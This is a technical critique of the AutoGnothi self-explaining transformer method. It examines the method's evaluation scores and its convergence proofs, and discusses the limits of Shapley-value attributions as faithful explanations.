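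The appendix to *Gnothi Seauton* seems to contradict this. It says that in AutoGnothi's classifier-training stage, which comes before the surrogate, "the classes come from the side branch". If the finished system also took its predictions from the side branch, freezing the backbone would guarantee nothing about accuracy, because a small new network would do the classifying.

The rest of the appendix suggests a less worrying reading. Classifying images is probably a warm-up for the side branch, whose weights then become the starting point for the surrogate and later for the explainer. After training, the developers merge the parts into one model and check that its predictions match the original classifier's, which would make no sense if the side branch made the predictions.

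In the main text's formula, the surrogate imitates the frozen original, but the appendix describes it as imitating "the classifier model", which after the warm-up stage could mean either the frozen original or the side branch. If the code used the side branch, the predictions would still be the same, but the explanations would describe a different classifier from the one making the predictions.

### The explanation scores

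The main evidence for AutoGnothi's explanations is its insertion and deletion scores, which the table gives for all seven models its developers tested. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better.

| Model and data | Insertion, ViT Shapley | Insertion, AutoGnothi | Deletion, ViT Shapley | Deletion, AutoGnothi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-tiny, ImageNette | 0.9824 | 0.9802 | 0.5243 | 0.5097 |
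| ViT-small, ImageNette | 0.9828 | 0.9791 | 0.6865 | 0.6667 |
| ViT-base, ImageNette | 0.9839 | 0.9874 | 0.8121 | 0.7954 |
| ViT-large, ImageNette | 0.9843 | 0.9837 | 0.7646 | 0.6570 |
| ViT-base, MURA (abnormal) | 0.9319 | 0.9292 | 0.4199 | 0.4116 |
| ViT-base, Pets | 0.9422 | 0.9384 | 0.4958 | 0.4888 |
| BERT-base, Yelp | 0.9620 | 0.9588 | 0.1725 | 0.1004 |

AutoGnothi has the better deletion score every time. Its insertion score is slightly worse in every case except ViT-base on ImageNette, the example that *Gnothi Seauton* features most. On Pets, RISE has a better insertion score (0.9581) than either. RISE is an older method that averages the model's outputs over many randomly masked copies of the image. On X-rays labelled normal, AutoGnothi is slightly better on insertion and slightly worse on deletion.

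Most of these gaps are small. For ViT-base on ImageNette, the deletion scores have a standard deviation of about 0.2 across photographs. With 1,000 photographs, the gap of 0.017 is less than two standard errors, assuming the two methods' scores are independent. Comparing the methods photograph by photograph would be more sensitive, but the developers don't report that comparison. AutoGnothi's explanations appear to score about as well as ViT Shapley's, with a small fraction of the trainable weights.

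The ViT Shapley scores in the table come from a version trained for the AutoGnothi paper, and it did worse than the original. Covert and colleagues reported deletion scores of 0.691 on ImageNette and 0.307 on MURA for the original, both better than AutoGnothi's. The two papers used different trained classifiers, so their scores are not strictly comparable, but the newer version may also have had a weaker explainer. Covert and colleagues trained theirs on batches of 64 images with 32 masks each, while the only batch size the AutoGnothi appendix gives for training an explainer is 2 images with 16 masks each.

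### What the scores leave out

Adding patches in random order gives an insertion score of 0.9578 for ViT-base on ImageNette, because the objects in these photographs are large and a few patches from anywhere are often enough to identify them. A perfect score is 1, so the range between random and perfect is only 0.04. Deletion separates the methods better, since a random order scores 0.9584 and AutoGnothi scores 0.7954. The insertion range is also wider on MURA and Pets, where a random order scores about 0.82 and 0.86.

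A more serious problem is that the explainer was trained to explain a surrogate's outputs, and these scores were also computed from a surrogate's confidences. If the surrogate relies on different patches from the original predictor, an explanation can score well and still be wrong about the predictor. There is some sign of a mismatch on Yelp, where AutoGnothi's surrogate was 92.8% accurate on partly hidden reviews, while the classifier it was meant to imitate was only 90.1% accurate on complete ones. If these were the same reviews, the two disagreed on at least 2.7% of them.

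The choice of surrogate may also explain some odd results from the test of different widths:

| r | Insertion | Deletion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.9894 | 0.8687 |
| 4 | 0.9857 | 0.7846 |
| 8 | 0.9874 | 0.7954 |
| 16 | 0.9720 | 0.6202 |
| 32 | 0.9520 | 0.5547 |

The narrowest side network (r = 32) has a lower insertion score than a random order, but its deletion score is by far the best. *Gnothi Seauton* concludes that narrow networks explain badly, which fits the insertion scores but not the deletion scores. Alternatively, narrowing the side network may also have weakened the surrogate. A surrogate that is less confident about partial images in general would lower both curves whatever the explainer did, making insertion look worse and deletion look better. Random-order scores at each width would settle this, but the paper gives them only for the standard setting.

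The same effect could partly explain why AutoGnothi is usually lower than ViT Shapley on both scores. The AutoGnothi paper reports using the "corresponding" surrogate for scoring, but it is unclear whether all methods shared one surrogate or each had its own.

Insertion and deletion also test only the ranking of the patches, so Covert and colleagues added tests of the attribution values. One measures how well the attributions of a random group of patches predict the change in output when that group is removed. They also repeated a version of the deletion test with a separately trained evaluator in place of the surrogate, and ViT Shapley still did best. *Gnothi Seauton* has no equivalent of either kind of check.

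AutoGnothi also doesn't report any error against exact Shapley values, although its claim of faithfulness depends on its explanations being close to them. Exact values are impractical to compute for 196 patches, but a very long run of KernelSHAP gives a usable reference. Covert and colleagues made such a comparison and found ViT Shapley about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 120,000 evaluations of the model. AutoGnothi's explainer has about a fortieth as many trainable weights as the one they tested. It may be just as accurate, but the published scores don't show whether it is.

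### When the predictor changes

Freezing ties the explainer to one version of the predictor. Suppose a hospital later fine-tunes its X-ray classifier on images from a new scanner. The side network still has the weights it learned from a surrogate of the old classifier, but its input features now come from altered layers. Nothing ensures that its explanations match the classifier's new predictions.

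The correction would hide the problem, because it would still make the attributions add up to the surrogate's output. The hospital could compare the surrogate's output on complete images with the new classifier's. A large gap would show that the explanations are out of date, although a small one would not show that they are right. The hospital would have to repeat both training stages to restore the original relationship between explainer and predictor.

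In *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025), Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues tried to give new classifiers the ability to explain their predictions without training an explainer for each one. They worked with CLIP, an OpenAI model that classifies an image by comparing the image's features with those of the class names. Their version also compares each image patch's features with those of the class names and uses the results as attributions.

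They first trained two copies of this model on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One copy learned only to classify, while the other also learned to reproduce attributions from KernelSHAP. Subtracting the first copy's weights from the second's gave what they call an explainability vector, τ. They then took classifiers that had been fine-tuned on ten other datasets, including cars, traffic signs and satellite images, and added a multiple of τ to their weights:

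$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{classifier}}+0.7\,\tau$$

Average accuracy fell from 89.0% to 88.6%. The rank correlation between the model's attributions and KernelSHAP's rose from −0.145 to 0.200, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. Training directly on each dataset's KernelSHAP attributions gave a correlation of only 0.242.

These correlations look low partly because the KernelSHAP attributions are noisy. Yoshikawa and colleagues used 500 masked copies of each image for a model with 49 patches, while KernelSHAP needs 100,000 or more to converge on models with 196 patches. They also ran KernelSHAP a second time on the same classifiers. The ten most important patches from the second run had an overlap of 0.211 with those from the first, on a scale from 0 to 1. The edited models' ten most important patches had a higher overlap with the first run, at 0.279.

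They also checked the attributions against the edited models' behaviour by masking patches and measuring the change in output. Across ten datasets and four measures, the attributions matched or beat KernelSHAP in 36 of 40 comparisons and beat random attributions in all 40.

It is less clear how much of the transferred ability is specific to each image. Adding a random vector of the same size had almost no effect on the attributions. But when the researchers trained on shuffled KernelSHAP attributions, pairing each ImageNet photograph with another's explanation, the resulting vector still produced 96% of the improvement in rank correlation, though only 57% of the improvement in identifying the most important patch. Much of the vector's effect therefore seems to be a general pattern of attribution that would suit many images, perhaps including a preference for certain positions.

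Task arithmetic also lacks AutoGnothi's guarantee that predictions stay the same. It edits the weights used for classification, so individual predictions can change even when average accuracy barely does. Larger multiples of τ tended to reduce accuracy further, most on the car dataset. Yoshikawa and colleagues recommend post-hoc explainers such as KernelSHAP when the deployed model must not be modified.

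## What the convergence theorems prove

*Gnothi Seauton* bases its claim of "theoretically guaranteed self-interpretability" on two theorems, one for each training stage. Theorem 1 is about the surrogate, the branch that imitates the predictor on partly hidden images, and is false as stated. Theorem 2 bounds the average distance between the explainer's attributions and the exact Shapley values. It is correct, but Covert and colleagues had already proved it, and it is only informative if the explainer's loss is extremely close to its minimum.

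*Gnothi Seauton* appeared at ICLR 2025, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference. A search found no published reply that examines its proofs, so the objections below to Theorem 1 have no outside confirmation. They rest on short calculations that readers can check.

### The bound on the explainer's error

Theorem 2 is the stronger of the two results:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\bigl[\|\phi_\theta(x,y)-\phi_v(x,y)\|\bigr]\;\le\;\sqrt{2H_{d-1}\bigl(\mathcal{L}_{\text{exp}}(\theta)-\mathcal{L}^{\star}_{\text{exp}}\bigr)}$$

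The left side is the average Euclidean distance between the explainer's attributions φ_θ and the surrogate's exact Shapley values φ_v. On the right, L_exp(θ) is the explainer's loss, L*_exp is the loss that the exact Shapley values would have, and their difference is the excess loss. H_{d−1} is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d−1), which is 1 for two features and about 5.85 for 196 patches.

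To prove this, fix one image and one class, and treat the d attributions as the unknowns. The loss is an average of squares, and each square compares a fixed number with a sum of attributions. It is therefore a quadratic function of the attributions, shaped like a bowl. Let δ_i be the explainer's error on patch i. The explainer's attributions and the exact values have the same total, so the errors sum to zero. The exact values sit at the bottom of the bowl, among attributions with that total, so the excess loss for this image depends only on the squares of the errors:

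$$\text{excess}=\mathbb{E}_S\Bigl[\bigl(\textstyle\sum_{i\in S}\delta_i\bigr)^2\Bigr]=(a-b)\,\|\delta\|^2$$

Here a is the probability that a random subset S contains a given patch, and b is the probability that it contains two given patches. Multiplying out the square gives the second equality. Since the errors sum to zero, the products of different errors add up to −‖δ‖².

So a − b is the probability that S contains one given patch but not another. If S has k patches, this probability is k(d − k)/(d(d − 1)). Under the Shapley kernel, the probability of size k is proportional to 1/(k(d − k)). The two factors of k(d − k) cancel, and the result is a − b = 1/(2H_{d−1}). Therefore

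$$\|\delta\|^2=2H_{d-1}\times\text{excess}$$

Averaging over images and taking the square root gives the theorem, because an average distance is never more than the root of the average squared distance. In Covert and colleagues' version of the proof, the key fact is that the bowl's smallest curvature is 1/H_{d−1}. (Curvature here is a second derivative, which is why it is twice a − b.)

The dog photograph example matches the formula. Its exact Shapley values are 0.25 and 0.15, with a loss of 0.0025. The corrected attributions in the earlier example were 0.34 and 0.06, and their loss is the average of (0.2 − 0.34)² and (0.1 − 0.06)², or 0.0106. The excess loss is therefore 0.0081. Since H₁ = 1, the formula gives a squared distance of twice the excess, or 0.0162. Calculating the distance directly gives the same result, because each attribution is off by 0.09 and 0.09² + 0.09² = 0.0162.

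The theorem holds only for attributions with the right total, which AutoGnothi's correction step ensures. Without that requirement, the earlier attributions of 0.2 and 0.1 would be wrong despite having zero loss.

The calculation above shows that the squared version is an equality, although both published proofs give it as an inequality. The equality lets us compare two explainers that use the same surrogate. L*_exp is the same for both and cancels out, so the difference between their losses, multiplied by 2H_{d−1}, is exactly the difference between their mean squared errors. AutoGnothi could have reported the losses of a full-size explainer and a side network trained on the same surrogate. Those losses would have shown how much accuracy the side network gave up, without anyone having to compute a Shapley value.

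The argument predates *Gnothi Seauton*. Grah and Thouvenot (2020), in *A Projected Stochastic Gradient Algorithm for Estimating Shapley Value*, treated the Shapley values of a single prediction as the solution to this least-squares problem and found them by gradient descent on the attributions. (Later papers cite them by their first names, as Simon and Vincent.) Covert and colleagues credit them with the step that finds the smallest curvature. *Gnothi Seauton* credits both papers and describes their results as covering "a single data point", but Covert and colleagues had already averaged over inputs, and their formula is identical to Theorem 2.

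### What the bound allows for 196 patches

Even a small excess loss can allow a large error in the explanation. Suppose an explainer for a vision transformer has an excess loss of 0.01, where the loss is an average squared difference between probabilities. The bound on the error is √(2 × 5.85 × 0.01), or about 0.34. If attributions add up to 1 and are spread evenly over 196 patches, each is about 0.005 and the whole list has a Euclidean norm of 1/14, or about 0.07. The allowed error is almost five times that norm.

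Real explanations are less even. Suppose the correct share is 0.05 for each of the 20 patches that cover the dog and zero for each background patch. The norm is now 0.22. A useless explainer that ignores the picture and gives every patch the same share would have an error of 0.21. By the equality above, its excess loss on this photograph would be only 0.0038. An explainer with an excess loss of 0.01 on the same photograph would have a larger error than the useless one.

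The loss can be small even when the attributions are bad, because each training step compares only a sum of attributions. If the explainer gives one patch too much attribution and another too little, the errors cancel whenever both patches are visible or both are hidden. In this example, the excess loss would have to be about 0.00004 to bring the error down to a tenth of the norm.

### What the bound leaves open

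Nobody knows the excess loss of a real explainer, because finding L*_exp would require the exact Shapley values. The dog photograph's 0.0025 shows that it isn't zero. Covert and colleagues showed how to estimate L_exp(θ) from a sample of new images and add a margin for sampling error, but they considered the result too loose to use as an evaluation metric.

Replacing L*_exp with zero always gives a valid but weaker bound. In the dog example, this bound on the error would be 0.07 even for an explainer that was exactly right. Covert and colleagues instead recommend using the loss to choose between explainers.

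Theorem 2 also doesn't show that training will bring the loss close to its minimum. The error goes to zero if it does, but whether it does has to be tested. Covert and colleagues compared their full-size explainer with KernelSHAP on 100 ImageNette photographs, running KernelSHAP until it converged, which took between 30 minutes and two hours per photograph. For the correct class, the two sets of attributions had a correlation of nearly 0.8. At a correlation of 0.8, the error is at least 60% as large as the variation among the exact values, even if the explainer's output is rescaled. The converged values also had a much better (lower) deletion score, 0.589 against 0.691. So even the full-size explainer fell well short of the optimum, and AutoGnothi's explainer is far smaller.

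*Gnothi Seauton* says Theorem 2 guarantees that a side network "can achieve performance on par with a fully trained explainer", but the proof doesn't refer to a side network. It treats the attributions as a list of numbers, so it would apply equally to a full-size explainer, a lookup table or the useless explainer above. The theorem would still hold even if a side network were too small to get near the minimum.

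AutoGnothi's developers also tested Froyo, a design that freezes the whole classifier and trains only a new output head for the explanations. Theorem 2 applies equally to both designs, but Froyo did worse on both measures, with an insertion score 0.038 lower than AutoGnothi's and a deletion score 0.141 higher. The developers attribute this to Froyo's small number of trainable weights.

Covert and colleagues found a smaller effect in the same direction. Their explainer had a test loss of 4.339 with a frozen backbone and 4.318 when they trained all the weights. Both explainers had the same target, so the difference of 0.021 is proportional to the difference in their mean squared errors. But losses this large can't be plain averages of squared differences between probabilities, and we can't convert the 0.021 into an error without knowing how the researchers scaled the losses.

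There is also slight doubt about whether AutoGnothi's training meets the theorem's conditions. The proof requires masks drawn from the Shapley kernel. Under another distribution, the k(d − k) factors would not cancel, and the minimum would generally not be at the Shapley values. The loss formula in *Gnothi Seauton* uses this kernel, but the appendix describes the explainer's masks as a slight change to the surrogate's, which are uniform over sizes. The only change it mentions is pairing each mask with its complement. If the code drew sizes uniformly, the explainer was learning a different attribution, but the description is probably just incomplete.

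The bound limits only the average error over inputs, and that error is measured against the surrogate's Shapley values. Theorem 1 is supposed to close the gap between the surrogate and the predictor.

### The surrogate theorem

Theorem 1 is about training the surrogate by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights β a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. After t steps of size α, it bounds the average divergence between the predictor's output on a whole image, f(x), and the surrogate's output on a partly hidden one:

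$$\mathbb{E}_{x,S}\Bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(f(x)\,\|\,g_{\beta_t}(x_S)\bigr)\Bigr]\;\le\;\frac{1}{2\mu}(1-\mu\alpha)^t\bigl(\mathcal{L}_{\text{surr}}(\beta_0)-\mathcal{L}^{\star}_{\text{surr}}\bigr)$$

Here β₀ is the starting weights, L*_surr is the lowest loss the surrogate can reach, and μ is the smallest curvature of the loss in any direction the weights can move. The factor (1 − μα)^t shrinks towards zero as training continues. If the theorem were true, a surrogate could therefore learn to match the predictor's full-image outputs almost perfectly, no matter how much of each image was hidden.

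That can't be right, because hiding part of an image destroys information. Suppose there are only two possible inputs, equally common. The predictor's output is (0.9, 0.1) for one and (0.1, 0.9) for the other. With everything hidden, the surrogate can't tell them apart and has to give both the same answer. The best answer is (0.5, 0.5), and its divergence from either prediction is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.37$$

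No amount of training can bring the average divergence below 0.37 nats (the logarithms are natural), but the bound tends to zero.

The theorem's bound fails even for a surrogate with a single weight β that outputs the probabilities σ(β) and 1 − σ(β), where σ is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−β)). This surrogate's loss is convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere. If training starts at β = 1 with steps of size 1, the loss falls from 0.49 towards 0.37, and the smallest curvature along the way is about 0.20. The theorem's bound is 0.31 before training starts, which is already lower than the actual loss, and 0.03 after ten steps.

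The mistake is in the last lines of the proof. For a loss with curvature of at least μ everywhere, and a small enough step size, the standard result is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{surr}}(\beta_t)-\mathcal{L}^{\star}_{\text{surr}}\;\le\;(1-\mu\alpha)^t\bigl(\mathcal{L}_{\text{surr}}(\beta_0)-\mathcal{L}^{\star}_{\text{surr}}\bigr)$$

The step after this line in *Gnothi Seauton* requires a bound on the loss itself, so L*_surr should move to the right side. The paper instead drops the term and introduces a factor of 1/(2μ) without explanation.

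In practice L*_surr is never zero. Covert and colleagues had shown that the surrogate's loss equals the divergence from the best possible answer plus a constant that the surrogate can't affect. For ImageNette, one can estimate part of that constant. If the classifier is almost certain about every photograph and the ten classes are equally common, a fully hidden photograph has a loss of about ln 10, or 2.3 nats. Fully hidden photographs come up once in 197 draws during training, so they add about 0.012 to the average loss. Nearly hidden photographs add more.

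### Why the loss is not convex

The proof has a second flaw, which would remain even if L*_surr were restored. The first lemma rests on an invalid inference that the loss is convex in the surrogate's weights because the KL divergence is convex in the surrogate's output and the output is a smooth function of the weights.

The loss may not be convex if a surrogate has two weights in sequence. For example, if the surrogate outputs the probability σ(β₁β₂) and the correct output is 0.9, the loss is zero when β₁β₂ = ln 9, or about 2.2. This happens when both weights are about 1.48 and when both are about −1.48. Halfway between these two points, both weights are zero, the output is 0.5 and the loss is 0.37. A convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends, so this loss isn't convex. The slope at the midpoint is also zero, so gradient descent that starts there stays there.

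The smallest curvature μ is also a problem. Doubling β₁ and halving β₂ doesn't change the output, so from any solution the loss is flat in some direction, which makes μ zero. The factor (1 − μα)^t then stays at 1, and 1/(2μ) is infinite. Transformers have many such flat directions. For example, attention multiplies one set of numbers, the queries, by another, the keys, so doubling all the queries and halving all the keys doesn't change what the network computes.

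Convexity is a safe assumption for Theorem 2 because the unknowns are the attributions for one image, and the loss is a simple quadratic function of them. Grah and Thouvenot could prove convergence rates for the same reason, since their gradient steps change the attributions directly and no network is involved. In Theorem 1, the unknowns are the network's weights θ. *Gnothi Seauton* blurs this distinction in its proof of Theorem 2 as well, where it labels the second derivatives as if they were taken with respect to θ. The wrong label doesn't affect that proof, because the calculation uses the attributions.

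Theorem 1 also covers only plain gradient descent on the exact average loss. The appendix describes training on small batches and lists AdamW, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, for the training stages before and after the surrogate. A theorem about plain gradient descent does not automatically apply to AdamW or to small-batch training.

### A repaired version

A correct version of Theorem 1 needs a different target. Let m(x_S) be the output of a perfect surrogate, which is the predictor's average output over all the images that share the visible patches x_S. Covert and colleagues' result lets us write the loss as

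$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{surr}}(\beta)=\mathcal{L}_0+\mathbb{E}_{x,S}\Bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(m(x_S)\,\|\,g_\beta(x_S)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where L₀ is the part that no surrogate can remove. In the two-input example, L₀ is 0.37.

The proof also needs an assumption that could be true of a network. One candidate is that, at every point training passes through, the squared length of the gradient is at least 2μ times the remaining excess loss. This rules out getting stuck but allows flat directions and several separate solutions. With a small enough step size, it gives

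$$\mathbb{E}_{x,S}\Bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(m(x_S)\,\|\,g_{\beta_t}(x_S)\bigr)\Bigr]\;\le\;\bigl(\mathcal{L}^{\star}_{\text{surr}}-\mathcal{L}_0\bigr)+(1-\mu\alpha)^t\bigl(\mathcal{L}_{\text{surr}}(\beta_0)-\mathcal{L}^{\star}_{\text{surr}}\bigr)$$

The second term vanishes with enough training, but the first remains because it measures how far the best side network of the chosen size falls short of a perfect surrogate. *Gnothi Seauton* presents Theorem 1 as a guarantee that a side network can do about as well as a fully trained surrogate. In the repaired version, this depends on the first term being small, which only an experiment can establish. Nobody has shown that the gradient assumption holds for AutoGnothi.

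### The gap between surrogate and predictor

The same equality limits how far a surrogate's mistakes can shift the explanation. Suppose that, for every subset of patches, the surrogate's output for the class is within ε of the correct average. The mistakes, as a function of the subset, are themselves a value function, so by the linearity axiom their Shapley values are the errors in the explanation. An equal split of the total mistake among the patches is off by at most 2ε on any subset, so its loss is at most 4ε². By the equality, the surrogate's explanation is then within a distance of about 2ε√(2H_{d−1}) of the correct one, or 6.8ε for 196 patches.

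A surrogate always within 0.01 could therefore shift the Shapley values by up to 0.07. In the example with 20 important patches, that is almost a third of the explanation's norm of 0.22. This error adds to the explainer's own, and the correction step can't remove it.

Even the repaired Theorem 1 would not give such an ε, because it bounds an average over subsets rather than every subset. The average also has the wrong weights. Images with exactly one visible patch make up about 0.5% of the surrogate's training but, under the Shapley kernel, 8.6% of the explainer's. The explanations therefore depend heavily on the surrogate's outputs for nearly empty images, on which it is rarely trained.

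Complete images offer a cleaner test. Nothing is hidden, so L₀ plays no part and a perfect surrogate would give exactly the predictor's output. AutoGnothi's developers could have reported how often the two disagree on complete inputs, but they published only the accuracy of each one against the true labels:

| Model and data | Predictor | Surrogate, ViT Shapley | Surrogate, AutoGnothi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
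| ViT-base, ImageNette | 99.44% | 99.39% | 99.59% |
| ViT-base, MURA | 81.86% | 82.33% | 81.39% |
| ViT-base, Pets | 94.69% | 94.69% | 94.22% |
| BERT-base, Yelp | 90.10% | 94.90% | 92.80% |

Matching accuracy is weak evidence that two models agree, but if their accuracies differ on the same inputs, they must disagree on some of them. The Yelp test inputs were probably the same, because all three accuracies correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 1,000, and the developers evaluated explanations on a fixed set of 1,000 reviews. If so, the ViT Shapley surrogate disagreed with the predictor on at least 4.8% of the reviews, compared with the minimum of 2.7% already noted for AutoGnothi's surrogate.

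*Gnothi Seauton* states that the surrogates' accuracy was measured on masked inputs. That would make the Yelp figures even stranger, because a model shown only part of each review would be beating one shown all of it. This is possible, since averaging can smooth out some of a classifier's mistakes, but the ImageNette figure suggests that the masking was light or absent. If the number of hidden patches was drawn uniformly at random, as in training, fully hidden photographs alone should cause errors on about 0.46% of inputs, which is more than the total reported error rate of 0.41%.

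The warm-up stage is a more likely explanation for Yelp. During it, AutoGnothi's side branch learned to classify inputs from the true labels, and the developers trained the entire network further for the ViT Shapley version. Both surrogates could have learned things about the reviews that the original 90.1%-accurate classifier had not. If the surrogates then imitated these newly trained classifiers, their Shapley values describe models that are better at the task than the one making the predictions.

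*Gnothi Seauton* cites as strengths of AutoGnothi that the surrogate "surpasses the original classifier in terms of prediction accuracy" and that its predictions degrade less as more patches are hidden. Both would be strengths in a classifier, but a surrogate is meant to reproduce the predictor's average output, including its mistakes and its uncertainty when little is visible. If the Yelp classifier wrongly labels a review negative because of a joke, a more accurate surrogate may label it positive, and the attributions would then explain a decision that the predictor didn't make.

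## Whether an exact Shapley value is a faithful explanation

An explainer that made no errors would return the predictor's exact Shapley values, which correctly give each feature's average contribution to the output. But people often want to know what would happen to the prediction if one feature changed, and exact Shapley values can be a poor guide to that. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials in which the researchers took a Shapley value near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the survival results.

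### The argument from the axioms

The case for treating Shapley values as faithful has three premises:

1. The value function v correctly describes what the model does when only some features are visible.
2. A faithful explanation gives each feature one number, and the numbers satisfy efficiency, symmetry, the dummy axiom and linearity.
3. For a given v, only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms.

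If all three are true, the Shapley value is the only faithful attribution. The uniqueness claim still appears in recent work, such as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026). Lundberg and Lee used a different set of properties, which *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) restates. The attributions must add up to the model's output, and a missing feature must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same, its attribution must not fall.

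The Shapley value is provably the only attribution that satisfies all the axioms, so any weakness must be in the choice of v or in the assumption that a faithful explanation has to satisfy them. Linearity has the least obvious connection to faithfulness. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, quote two game theorists who called it "mathematically convenient". Without linearity, other attributions satisfy the remaining axioms, including one that gives nothing to features that never change the output and splits the total equally among the rest. For the dog photograph, that attribution would give each half 0.2, whereas the Shapley values are 0.25 and 0.15.

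Kumar and colleagues accept that linearity gives sensible results for additive models, whose output is a sum of one term per feature. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. This is how much the output would change if the feature took its average value instead.

One objection to Shapley values is that they can mislead when features interact. Suppose a model multiplies its features together, and the features are independent with an average of zero. The expected output is then zero unless every feature is known, so all features get equal credit whatever their values. With inputs of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5. Equal credit makes sense for measuring the effect of setting one feature to its average, because the output falls to zero whichever feature is chosen. But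 it is misleading for someone deciding which feature to increase, because adding 0.1 to the smaller input doubles the output, while adding 0.1 to the larger one raises it by 1%.

### AND and OR

Suppose one bank approves a loan only if the applicant has both an income and a guarantor (AND), while another requires at least one (OR). An applicant has both, so both banks approve. We hide a feature by setting it to zero, which treats the applicant as if they lacked it.

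| Visible features | AND bank | OR bank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Income | 0 | 1 |
| Guarantor | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The feature added second contributes 1 at the AND bank, while the feature added first contributes 1 at the OR bank. Each feature comes first in half of the orders, so both features have a Shapley value of 0.5 at both banks. But if the applicant loses the guarantor, the AND bank rejects the application and the OR bank still approves it. Someone who sees only the attributions can't tell which will happen.

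Any other attribution that satisfies efficiency and symmetry would have the same problem. The total to share is 1 and the two features are interchangeable, so each must get 0.5. The effects of removing one feature at a time add up to 2 at the AND bank and 0 at the OR bank, rather than 1.

Averaging over a hidden feature's possible values, as in the earlier loan example, distinguishes these two banks. If all four kinds of applicant are equally common, each feature gets a Shapley value of 0.375 at the AND bank and 0.125 at the OR bank. But this method fails to distinguish some other models. Suppose one model gives a score of 1 to applicants with both features, 0.5 to those with one and 0 to those with neither. Another gives 1 to applicants with both or neither, and 0 to everyone else. For an applicant with both, each feature has a Shapley value of 0.25 in either model. If that applicant lost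 both features, their score would fall to 0 under the first model but stay at 1 under the second.

One reply is to report interactions as well. For two features, the interaction is

$$v(\text{both})-v(\text{income})-v(\text{guarantor})+v(\text{neither})$$

With hidden features set to zero, the pairwise interaction is +1 for the AND bank and −1 for the OR bank. It is the shared block of value from the uniqueness proof. Together with the Shapley values and the starting output, it determines the whole table. Pairwise interactions are hard to use at scale because 196 patches have 19,110 pairs. They also don't fully describe interactions among three or more patches.

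The explainer's loss at the exact Shapley values is a warning sign that takes less computation. The loss was 0.0025 for the dog photograph and 0.25 for both banks. A large loss means that the features interact, but we can't tell from it whether they interact like AND or like OR.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more general result about attribution methods that are complete and linear. A complete method satisfies the efficiency axiom, so its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline distribution, such as the training data. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of one-feature functions, it gives each feature the attribution that feature would get if its function were the whole model. Their examples are SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradient along a path from a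 baseline to the input.

The user wants to know how the output responds when one feature varies within a small interval around its current value. The theorem requires that the feature can vary continuously and that some of the baseline data lie outside the interval. It also requires that the class of possible models include ones that combine the local behaviour in question with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, as sufficiently large networks built from ReLU units, a standard component, can do.

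Now take any two local behaviours, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". Any test that tries to tell them apart from the attributions alone satisfies

$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

Here specificity is the lowest probability that the test correctly identifies the first behaviour, across all models that have it. Sensitivity is the same measure for the second behaviour. No test has a better guarantee than a coin flip, which scores 0.5 on each.

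For a model with one feature, completeness makes the attribution equal to the output minus the average output. Suppose a bank's model uses only income and gives an applicant a score of 0.6, and the score rises with income near hers. If the average score is 0.4, her income gets an attribution of +0.2. The bank could then change only the scores of people with much higher or lower incomes until the average was 0.8. Her income would now get −0.2, although nothing had changed near her. Both attributions are also possible in a model where the score falls with income near hers. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because a model with many features might depend on only one of them.

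The theorem covers the worst case, and trained networks might behave better, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a simple family of models, *ax^n* − *x*, with *a* drawn at random. Under mild conditions on the baseline, the sign of the attribution disagreed with the sign of the slope at *x* = 1 between 25% and 50% of the time.

They also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten networks and picked 20 test inputs, then varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They checked whether the attributions predicted which direction of change would increase the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. On tabular data, simpler methods such as the gradient sometimes did much better, but on images every method performed close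 to chance.

The image results are weak evidence about AutoGnothi, because each feature was a single pixel, while AutoGnothi's features are patches of 256 pixels. The researchers also approximated SHAP on images by blocking out groups of pixels, and this approximation may have caused some of the failure.

### One model, several exact answers

The choice of masking affects the attributions even for a very simple model. Suppose a model approves everyone with a high income and rejects everyone else. The data also include postcodes, which the model ignores. Half the people have high incomes and live in rich postcodes, and the other half have low incomes and live in poor ones. The table gives the exact Shapley values for a high-income applicant.

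| How hidden features are filled in | Income | Postcode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set to "low income" and "poor postcode" | 1 | 0 |
| Drawn from the data, ignoring the visible features (interventional) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Drawn from people who match the visible features (conditional) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

All three rows satisfy the four axioms. The conditional method credits the postcode because knowing it reveals the applicant's income, and therefore the decision. The dummy axiom doesn't prevent this because it applies only to features that never change v, and the postcode does change v here. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* notes that only the interventional version guarantees a value of zero for a feature the model ignores.

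Kumar and colleagues call the choice between these two methods a "catch-22". Conditional values can help an auditor find proxies, such as a postcode that stands in for race, but the values depend on which features the auditor lists. Leaving out the postcode would raise income's attribution from 0.25 to 0.5 without changing any decision.

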